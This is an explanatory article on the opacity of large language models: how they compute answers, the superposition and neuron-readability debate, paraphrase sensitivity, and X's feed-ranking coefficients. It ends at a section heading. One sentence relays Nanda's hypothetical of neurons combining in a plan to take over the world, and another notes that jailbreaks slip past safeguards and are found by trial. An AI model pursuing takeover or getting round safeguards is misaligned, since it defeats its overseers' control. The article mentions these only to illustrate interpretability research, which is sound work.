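# Why large language models are hard to inspect, and why rewording a question can change their answers

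## What is known and unknown about how a language model answers

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to write replies to people's questions, one small piece of text at a time. Researchers often call such a program a black box, meaning that anyone can observe its inputs and outputs but nobody can follow how it works. Feed-ranking systems, which select and order the posts or videos each user of a social platform sees, are also known as black boxes.

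A language model computes its answers using additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations, and its developer can record every result. But nobody can yet use that record to fully explain why the model gave one answer rather than another. The lack of a full explanation matters more because rewording a question can change the answer even when the meaning stays the same.

### One question, step by step

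When someone asks a language model "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the program first splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word or, according to *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), a single letter. This question would probably become ten tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, though models differ. A chatbot also adds markers that separate the user's turn from the reply, and usually puts standing instructions from the developer before the question.

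The model looks up each token in a large table, which gives a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the token's embedding. The ten tokens thus become ten lists. The numbers in the table are part of the model's weights, which are set during training, stay the same from question to question, and determine what the model computes from any given text. The model also computes new numbers, called activations, for each text it processes.

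The ten lists now pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. After every layer there is one updated list for each token position, and researchers call such a list a hidden state (*VISIT* (2023) uses the term for the value at one layer for one token). A layer does its work in two parts. The first, attention, is the only place where information moves between positions. A layer contains many attention heads side by side, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the calculation for a single head, which in slightly simplified notation is

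$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q\,(x_j W_K)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\; x_j W_V W_O .$$

Here $x_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, the four $W$s are tables of weights, and $d_h$ is the length of the shorter lists the head uses. The left-hand formula scores every earlier position $j$ against the current one and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The right-hand formula then mixes the earlier hidden states in those shares. At the question mark, the last position, one head might take most of its mixture from "Dallas" and another from "capital". Because $j$ never exceeds $i$, no position can draw on words that come after it.

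The second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second table. The numbers between these two multiplications are the activations of the network's neurons. Ferrando and colleagues report one interpretation in which the first table acts as a set of pattern detectors and the second holds what each detector contributes when its pattern appears. The layer adds the results of both its parts to the hidden state, so the last hidden state is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added.

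Only the total at the last position matters for the next token. A final table of weights converts it into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "Austin", 3 for "Houston" and 2 for "Dallas". The probabilities would come to about 84%, 11% and 4%. Only the differences count. Adding 10 to all three logits would change nothing, and a lead of 2 makes "Austin" about 7.4 times as likely as "Houston" whatever the other scores are. That lead, the difference between the logits of the two leading answers, is the margin.

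The program still has to pick a token, a step that engineers call decoding. It can always take the most probable one, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question can get different answers. If it picks "Austin", it appends the word to the text and runs the whole calculation again on eleven tokens, then on twelve, and so on until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Many current models first write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text before the answer, in the same way. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a different choice early on can change the rest of the reply.

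### What training does to the weights

A new model starts with random weights and produces gibberish. Developers then train it on an enormous collection of text. At each position, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, computes a penalty that grows as this probability shrinks (the negative logarithm, $-\log p$), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities, so lowering the penalties makes the training corpus more probable, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as maximising its likelihood. Sentences that mention that Austin is the capital of Texas repeatedly push some of the weights towards values that make "Austin" likely in the right places, without anyone entering the fact directly.

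A model at this stage continues documents rather than answering questions. It may well follow the Dallas question with another quiz question, because lists of quiz questions are common in its training text. In instruction tuning, the developer trains the same weights further on sample conversations. Usually, people or automatic checks then score the model's replies, and further training raises the probability of replies like the ones that scored well. After instruction tuning, the model answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. But this training also only adjusts the weights, which still contain no rule that a programmer could look up and read.

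### Where the developers' knowledge stops

A developer knows exactly what the architecture is, what value each weight has, what code does the arithmetic and, for any question, what activations the model computes on the way to its answer. Someone who repeats the calculation with the same settings, always choosing the most probable token, will get the same reply, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

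Breaking a model's output into parts does not explain why the model gave it. Since every layer only adds to the hidden state, the logit of "Austin" is a sum with one term for each attention head, one for each feed-forward network and one for the original embedding. Ferrando and colleagues write out this sum, which is exact if one holds a rescaling step near the end fixed. A developer could thus report that a certain head in the twentieth layer raised the logit of "Austin" by 0.8. But the head added 0.8 because of the hidden states that reached it, which depended on all the layers below, and those layers behaved as they did because of the weights that training gave them. Tracing these causes further back does not lead to anything that a person would accept as the reason for the answer.

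Developers admit that they don't fully understand how their models answer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that a video game character says a line because a programmer wrote it, but when a model summarises a financial document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it picks certain words over others. He compared building a model to growing a plant, because the company sets the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but nobody designs the mechanisms that emerge from them and produce the answers.

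### Burrell's three sources of opacity

Amodei's kind of ignorance is only one of the things people mean when they complain that an algorithm is opaque. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity, and her division still holds up well. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or state conceals how its system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most of the people a system affects have never learned to read code. The third is a mismatch between the way a learning system computes, over huge numbers of quantities at once, and the way people reason. One of Burrell's examples was a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its internal units did not divide the job into steps a person would name, such as looking for a loop or a horizontal bar.

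The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Disclosure or an outside audit can address secrecy, and teaching can address a lack of skill. None of these does much about the mismatch, which remains even when a competent engineer has full access to the system.

An outsider faces all three obstacles with a closed chatbot, whose developer keeps the weights private. Users do not have the weights or the training data, and they usually do not have the full standing instructions. Most could do little with them anyway. Inside the company, secrecy and lack of expertise are much smaller problems. Amodei's admission is informative because he runs a company that has all this information and employs specialists to study its models, and he still could not give the reasons for what they do.

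The third source is clearest in open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, although their developers often keep the training data secret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, worked on one such model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and could record and alter any of its activations. The model has about 35 billion weights. A person reading one weight per second without stopping would need about 1,100 years to read them all, and would learn very little, because a single weight has no meaning apart from the others.

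Researchers now disagree about how wide the mismatch is. Many had held that networks could not be read directly because of polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to several apparently unrelated things. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in current models are readable, though he calls this a working hypothesis. He works at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the insides of AI models, as do Tigges and colleagues. If his hypothesis holds, the third barrier is lower than Burrell's account suggests, though a network with millions of readable parts would still be a lot to read.

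Feeds are harder for outsiders to inspect than chatbots. A chatbot user has at least written most of the input, but a feed's input includes the platform's records of what this user and others have watched, skipped and liked, as well as the pool of posts that could have appeared. The user sees none of this in full. By the strict definition, a feed is hardly even a black box, since an outsider can observe the output but only a fraction of the input. Secrecy is therefore the main obstacle here, and lack of skill is an obstacle as usual. The mismatch also matters to the extent that learned models with very many inputs do the ranking.

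### Explaining one answer and predicting the next

People who say "we don't understand how it works" can also mean two different things. One is that nobody can explain a particular output, such as what in the question and the computation led the model to answer "Austin". The other is that nobody can predict the model's behaviour in general, including how it will answer questions nobody has asked it yet. A loan applicant needs an explanation, and Amodei mentions mortgage assessments, where the law requires reasons for a decision. A hospital considering a system cares more about prediction, because it wants to know how often the system will fail and on what.

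Anthropic's researchers have partly explained how a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They trace circuits, which are groups of connected internal parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. As Amodei summarises the result, one circuit leads from an internal pattern for "Dallas" to a pattern for "Texas", and another leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". This is a good explanation of one answer, and more satisfying than a list of numerical values. Researchers would still have to check whether the model uses the same circuits when the question is about Montreal and its province, or when the Dallas question is worded differently. When Amodei was writing in 2025, they had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

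People can often predict a language model's answers without knowing how it works. If a model has answered 990 out of 1,000 questions about capitals correctly, it will probably get the next one right. The less the next question resembles those 1,000, the less reliable this prediction is. Running the model shows how it answers a given prompt, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of ten tokens, too many to test. Developers have no shorter way to find out how a model would answer all of them. For example, some prompts, called jailbreaks, get around a model's safeguards, and according to Amodei, developers can discover that one exists only by trying prompts until they find it.

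Better knowledge of a model's parts may eventually provide the shorter route to predicting its reply. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a short description of what a neuron does and gave it to a second model, which then judged whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. But predicting when a neuron fires is still far from predicting the reply. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, had a similar reservation about Cammarata's claim, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. A neuron that plainly detects pointed objects could still take part in something quite different when it fires together with others.

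### What counts as a rewording

Rewording is the simplest way to find out how far one observed answer can serve as a forecast of the next. A rewording is a change to a prompt that keeps its meaning. For instance:

- What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?
- Which city is the capital of the state that Dallas is in?

Anyone who knows the answer to a question also knows the answer to its paraphrase. The instructions for writing paraphrases in *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) require the two questions to have the same truth conditions, with no new sub-questions. "What is the capital of Texas?" doesn't qualify, although the correct answer is still Austin, because it supplies a step that the original question leaves to the model. A version that also asks when the city was founded doesn't qualify either, because it adds a sub-question.

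If rewording a question changes its meaning, a different answer may be correct, so experimenters have to check that their paraphrases preserve the meaning. For *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues had a language model write the paraphrases and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. A language model then judged whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a separate program tested whether each version logically implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and reached 92 to 98% agreement, depending on the set of questions, so a few pairs that differ in meaning probably remain. Faghih and colleagues also used deterministic decoding, so that a difference between two answers could not come from random sampling.

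Two questions with the same literal meaning can differ in tone, and tone sometimes carries information. A user asking for advice might reasonably get different replies to a blunt question and a hesitant one. Faghih and colleagues accept that variety can be welcome in a summary or a story, but they tested factual questions and mathematical problems, where polite phrasing should not change the answer.

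## Why a model's internal computation is hard to read

Anyone who has a model's weights can record every number it computes for two wordings of a question and compare the records, but the comparison seldom explains much. This is because the records are enormous, the computation behind an answer spans many layers, several parts can do the same job, and a single part often seems to respond to unrelated things.

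### Size and depth

Qwen3-8B is a small open-weight model by current standards, but it has 442,368 neurons, with 12,288 in each of its 36 layers. The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) reports experiments on every one of them. The model computes a new activation for every neuron at every token, so a 100-token reply involves about 44 million activations.

Depth makes these numbers harder to interpret. A neuron in the twentieth layer takes as input a hidden state to which nineteen earlier layers have added their results, and the sum doesn't show which layer added what. In the Dallas question, the step from Texas to Austin depends on an earlier step from Dallas to Texas. Someone who looked only at the later layers would find Texas already in the hidden state but couldn't tell how it got there.

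Sometimes a fault can be traced to a small part of a model. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave an OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, access to the weights of the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which tended to repeat the same fragments of reasoning until it reached its length limit. The Russian-language article *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* ("Like Gene Editing for Neural Networks", 2026) reports that Astra traced the repetition to a particular direction in the weights of layers 15 and 19 and changed 131,072 of about 800 million weights, or 0.016%. The share of answers that reached the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, and the score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

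The researchers then tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which seldom repeated itself, and got no significant improvement in mathematics. Its ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single local fault that a small edit could remove, whereas the looping was one behavior with a source that Astra could find. One very small model is weak evidence about larger ones.

### Several parts that do the same job

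To test whether a part of a network matters, researchers usually switch it off and see whether the answer changes. This test can mislead when several parts do the same job. Suppose "Austin" leads "Houston" by a margin of 2, and three paths through the network each add 1.5 to the margin while everything else takes away 2.5. Switching off any one path leaves a margin of 0.5, so the model still answers "Austin". An experimenter who tried the paths one at a time would conclude that none mattered. Switching off two together brings the margin to −1, and the answer becomes "Houston".

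Real facts behave somewhat like this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both affiliated with Anthropic, usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, because the model recalled the fact through several paths. They also found that the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact. This suggests that a researcher could still read the neurons by following all the paths, though the redundancy makes that more work.

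In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq suspects that the problem grows with model size. He suggests that destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2, a model from 2019, might change its predictions a good deal, while doing the same to GPT-4 might have much less effect, because the remaining 5% could still get many of the most common next tokens roughly right. This is a conjecture, and nobody has counted GPT-4's circuits. If Bushnaq is right, a researcher could remove most of a large model's structure and see only a small rise in its average error.

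### Neurons that respond to several things

A model's computation would be easier to read if each neuron had a plain meaning, but early findings suggested that most did not. The standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to unrelated things, is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. In 2020, Chris Olah and several co-authors reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how puzzling such neurons were to the people who found them.

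Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. Cammarata recalls that Anthropic researchers had people rate the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023, and that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, he and his colleagues at OpenAI found that, by their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons in another model were interpretable.

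The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated concepts. If every neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could hold at most 1,000 concepts. Dogs alone might use up several, since recognising them well also requires concepts for a dog's face or an unusual breed. Overlapping lets the network store more concepts, but causes some confusion between them.

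### Three concepts in two neurons

The smallest useful example has two neurons and three concepts. Treat the activations of the two neurons as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point, and give each concept a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the concepts are bread, Tuesday and violin. When a concept is present, the network moves the point one unit in that concept's direction. A later layer detects a concept by measuring how far the point lies along its direction (the dot product of the two). If only bread is present, the reading for bread is 1, but the readings for Tuesday and violin are both cos 120° = −0.5, even though neither concept is present. Researchers call these false readings interference.

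| Concepts present | Reading for bread | Reading for Tuesday | Reading for violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bread and Tuesday | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is present, a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the interference. When two are present, each registers at only half its strength, and when all three are present, their directions cancel and the network loses all of them. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about one text in 3,400. If each occurs in half of all texts, two or more appear together in half of them.

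Each of the three directions has one meaning, but both neurons respond to unrelated things. The horizontal neuron's activation is 1 for bread and −0.5 for either of the other two. The vertical neuron's activation is 0 for bread, and 0.87 and −0.87 for the other two. Someone who recorded only the neurons might never find the directions.

Concepts can interfere less in larger networks. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically interfere by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, instead of 0.5, so a network could store far more concepts than it has dimensions with little interference between any two. But interference adds up when many concepts are present at once. With 100 others at full strength, random interference comes to roughly 0.16.

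Polysemantic neurons are neurons that fire on unrelated concepts, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition as one explanation for them. Two neurons could also store just two concepts, along perpendicular directions at 45 and 135 degrees. The concepts would not interfere with each other, yet each neuron would respond to both. Random starting weights may also play a part. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* cites work in which they alone can leave a constant fraction of neurons polysemantic, depending on the ratio of concepts to neurons.

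If superposition is the right explanation, researchers have to find the hidden directions before they can study anything else. Many trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to propose them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, this work was in trouble by 2024 and 2025. Different teams got different results from the same model, and a direction that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to text with no logical connection to religion. The Stanford researcher Christopher Potts was more optimistic about the same period. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he wrote that success stories were multiplying, though he acknowledged that he and his colleagues were used to scepticism and dismissal.

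### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In an essay on 15 October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field, himself included, had misread its main evidence. He reexamined the images that make neuron 4e:55 respond and concluded that they share a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. These extra cases are the best argument for his reading, because nobody would predict them from a list of cats and cars.

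The new reading is compatible with the old one. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. Cat legs, which Olah and his co-authors had also listed, fit the V shape less obviously.

The original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. Cammarata and his co-authors interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

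He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original, but he considers 99 to 100% of those in the new version easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks combine unrelated concepts in one neuron when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have done this the most.

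This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons is not what made InceptionV1 hard to interpret. The evidence depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret, although he has put the model online for others to check. InceptionV1 also classifies images, so the result may not apply to language models.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases where a language model's neurons seem polysemantic by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new uses during training that are related to its earlier ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes another example in his newsletter, thezvi. A neuron in a frontier model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some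 Bengali text and to web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

Superposition and recursive generalization both predict that some neurons will respond to examples that look varied. The two explanations differ on whether those examples are related, but a researcher who looks hard enough can find some relation between almost any two things. A proposed meaning for a neuron therefore needs to be tested on new text that could show it is wrong.

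### What the 90% figure counts

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and the researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4%.

A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in many recent models can have either, because each one multiplies two quantities together:

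$$a=\operatorname{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be negative. The neuron then adds its activation $a$ times a fixed list of numbers, $w$, to the hidden state, so a negative activation pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction from a positive one.

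Examining the two signs separately is reasonable because they have opposite effects. But a neuron that detects one thing at its positive pole and something unrelated at its negative pole then counts as two successes, where an older study might have counted one polysemantic neuron. In the bread, Tuesday and violin example, the vertical neuron's positive pole responds only to Tuesday and its negative pole only to violin, while the horizontal neuron's positive pole responds only to bread. Three of the four poles respond to a single concept, even though the network stores its concepts in superposition. A high share of such poles is therefore not enough to rule out superposition.

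Many people compared the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, a comparison Mowshowitz rejects in thezvi. The 1.7% was a share of whole neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model than Qwen3-32B. The test was also different. In 2023 the OpenAI team had a language model write an explanation of each neuron, then scored the explanation on how well it predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron with one main function could fail that test because the explanation was clumsy or because the tools were poor at predicting weak activations.

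Hindustan Times gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and used modern AI tools to judge that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The model is the same as in 2023, so the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools and a different standard, but it is harder to say how much is due to each.

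Any measure of how many things neurons respond to depends on how strongly a neuron must fire before a researcher counts the example. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so with a loose cutoff it appears to respond to several related subjects instead of one ship. The figure also depends on what counts as one thing. The method in *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks each neuron's behaviour into small conditions and groups them by meaning. It found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, before a further refining step. It separates causation from prepositional usage, for example, though someone else might call both grammar. Cammarata accepts that the figures depend on thresholds like these and considers why things share a neuron far more important than the score.

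### Replies and follow-up work

The essay excited people outside interpretability research more than those inside it, according to one observer whom Mowshowitz quotes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", the International Business Times reported. He thought the essay defined a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. A related objection is that understanding a model also requires an account of how neurons connect into circuits. Head Topics attributes this argument to Nanda, while Singularity Hub attributes it to another researcher, Jacob Hilton. Dean Ball welcomed the essay in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, but warned that Cammarata might well be wrong, or right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from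 them.

Nanda's complaint about definitions is partly about missing tests, and the companion paper that Cammarata had promised supplied some. Tigges, Cammarata and three colleagues published it on 10 November 2026. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at each step, which raised the model's loss (its average penalty for wrong predictions) by only 2.9%. They also grouped the uses of each neuron into "modes", according to which earlier parts of the model drive it and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

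Tigges and colleagues did more than check whether their neuron descriptions sounded right. When they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description, they recovered 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off. They could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A claim of recursive generalization needs this kind of test on new text. However, they do not show that every neuron is simple, and they accept that some really are polysemantic.

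Their sparsity measurements all come from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a short blog post by a pseudonymous author, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep at every token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest Gemma 3 has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Nobody has reviewed this work, but the experiment is simple enough to repeat. It suggests that larger models give researchers more to read for each token, even if single neurons become easier to understand, as Cammarata expects.

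A 2.9% rise in loss could also hide large errors on a few tokens. If the average penalty, $-\log p$, is 2, the rise adds an average of 0.058 per token. Every prediction may have become slightly worse, or 99 tokens in 100 may be unaffected while the probability of the hundredth falls by a factor of about 330. The average cannot show which case applies. The second would be a major problem if the affected tokens were the ones that carried the facts, and Bushnaq's conjecture about large models gives a reason to take it seriously.

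Shone and Dunlap's work of 23 November is the closest thing to an outside check on the claim about meanings. They looked at what a neuron adds to the hidden state as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both when the question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs but has one meaning if judged by its output. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure does not count neurons that contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another.

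Independent support for using neurons as units of analysis also predates the essay. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons are as sparse a set of units as those produced by sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits directly. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image model, explanations of individual neurons did worse than explanations of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet's representations extended over many neurons, so no single neuron captured them. Cammarata could reply that he expects trouble in old architectures, but the result does show that not all neural networks have readable neurons.

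As of the end of November 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the Qwen3-32B audit, so the 90% figure is still Goodfire's own estimate. Several groups using different methods have now found support for the claim that most neurons in modern language models have a readable main function.

### How named neurons combine

Even if researchers had an accurate description of every neuron in a model, they could not explain an answer without knowing how strongly each neuron fired and what the neurons did together. In the example with three paths to "Austin", the descriptions of the neurons are the same whether the margin is 2 or −1, and the answer depends only on how strongly they fire.

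Two parts of a model can also have an effect together that neither has alone. Suppose a neuron fires only when its total input exceeds 1.5, and two earlier neurons can each supply 1. It fires only if both are on. A researcher who switched on the earlier neurons one at a time would describe each accurately but miss the interaction. Nanda's worry is an extreme version of this. His example was a neuron for pointed objects that combines with one for socks as part of a plan to take over the world.

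Testing all the combinations of neurons directly is impractical. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each neuron of Qwen3-8B up and down, one neuron at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 cases the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including one in which it claimed to be a smallpox virus. The pushes were very strong, and another model classified the replies. This one question required almost 1.9 million replies. Qwen3-8B has about 98 billion pairs of neurons, and each pair can be pushed in four combinations of up and down.

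Single neurons have also proved only moderately useful for detecting harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier can weigh many activations together, and some of the evidence of harm probably lies in those combinations.

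Cammarata is more hopeful about combinations than his critics. He compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each neuron researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, so a whole network might be easier to understand than one isolated part. A search for "deception", for instance, would start from an idea that may not match the parts the model uses, and a more complete map could show what those parts are. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

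## How feeds are ranked and why outsiders cannot reconstruct a ranking

A feed-ranking system is built around a neural network, so the difficulty of interpreting neurons also makes it hard to explain why a particular post came first. Other software chooses which posts the network scores, combines its predictions using a formula that engineers can edit, and then removes or moves some of the posts. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for most of these steps, so its feed can serve as the example.

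### From a few thousand posts to 35

When someone opens For You, X's default feed, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. A system called Phoenix finds others by turning the user and each post into lists of numbers, as a language model does with tokens, and retrieving posts that look promising for that user. This description comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned guide to the code that X released in August 2026. Its writer used AI to trace the code. Other sources give the same values for two of the guide's main figures, but most of the smaller details come only from the guide.

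Phoenix then predicts how this user would react to each post. It makes about sixty predictions per post, including the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, copy its link or report it, and the number of seconds they will spend looking at it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) counts only 13 such predictions in a repository that still carries Twitter's name. The approach is not peculiar to X. Facebook (2021) described its own prediction step as

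$$Y_{ijt} = f(x_{ijt1},\, x_{ijt2},\, \dots,\, x_{ijtC})$$

where $Y_{ijt}$ is the predicted reaction of user $j$ to post $i$ at time $t$, and each $x$ is a characteristic such as the type of post or the relationship between viewer and author. In Facebook's example, a user called Juan often interacts with Saanvi, who has just posted a video of herself running. The predicted probability that he will like it is high. It is lower for Wei's photo of a cocker spaniel, because Juan has engaged more with videos than with photos.

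X then combines the predictions into a single score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k c_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the prediction for reaction $k$, and $c_k$ is the number X multiplies it by. X calls these multipliers weights, but they are set in a configuration file rather than by training, so "coefficients" is a safer word. In 2023 the coefficient was 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), relayed a claim that a reply was worth 27 retweets. That should be 27 likes, since 13.5 divided by 0.5 is 27.

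Suppose a user has two candidate posts, and only likes and replies count.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score in 2023 | Score in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 20% | 1% | 0.235 | 0.150 |
| Post B | 5% | 3% | 0.430 | 0.175 |

In 2023, post A scored 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from likes and 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.135 from replies. Post B scored 0.025 from likes and 0.405 from replies, so it ranked higher even though the user was four times as likely to like post A. By August 2026, X had cut the reply coefficient from 13.5 to 5 and left the like coefficient at 0.5. Post B still ranks higher, but its lead has fallen from 0.195 to 0.025. Post A would rank higher if the reply coefficient were below 3.75.

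Each coefficient is multiplied by the predicted probability that one particular viewer will take an action, such as reporting the post, not by the number of likes or replies the post already has. The August code gives a report a coefficient of −234 and a like a coefficient of 0.5, so many users wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their coefficient has to be large to have any effect on the ranking. Reports by other people might still affect the post through moderation or later training, but not through this formula.

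The software then multiplies the scores of some posts by 0.75: those from accounts the user doesn't follow, and replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. If post B comes from a stranger, its score falls to 0.131, and post A ranks higher as long as it is an original post from someone the user follows. If the user and the author of post A follow each other, the reply coefficient for that post can rise from 5 to 20, which would give it a score of 0.3. The software also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, which fits the formula $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5^{\,n-1}$ for the $n$th post.

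A further step balances score against variety among the remaining posts. The system picks 50 posts and shows 35, because separate visibility checks may still remove some. Posts from accounts the user follows skip 26 of these checks, so X can show a post to its author's followers while hiding it from everyone else. Finally, the software may reorder the posts so that advertisements sit next to suitable ones.

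### Why the formula is not enough

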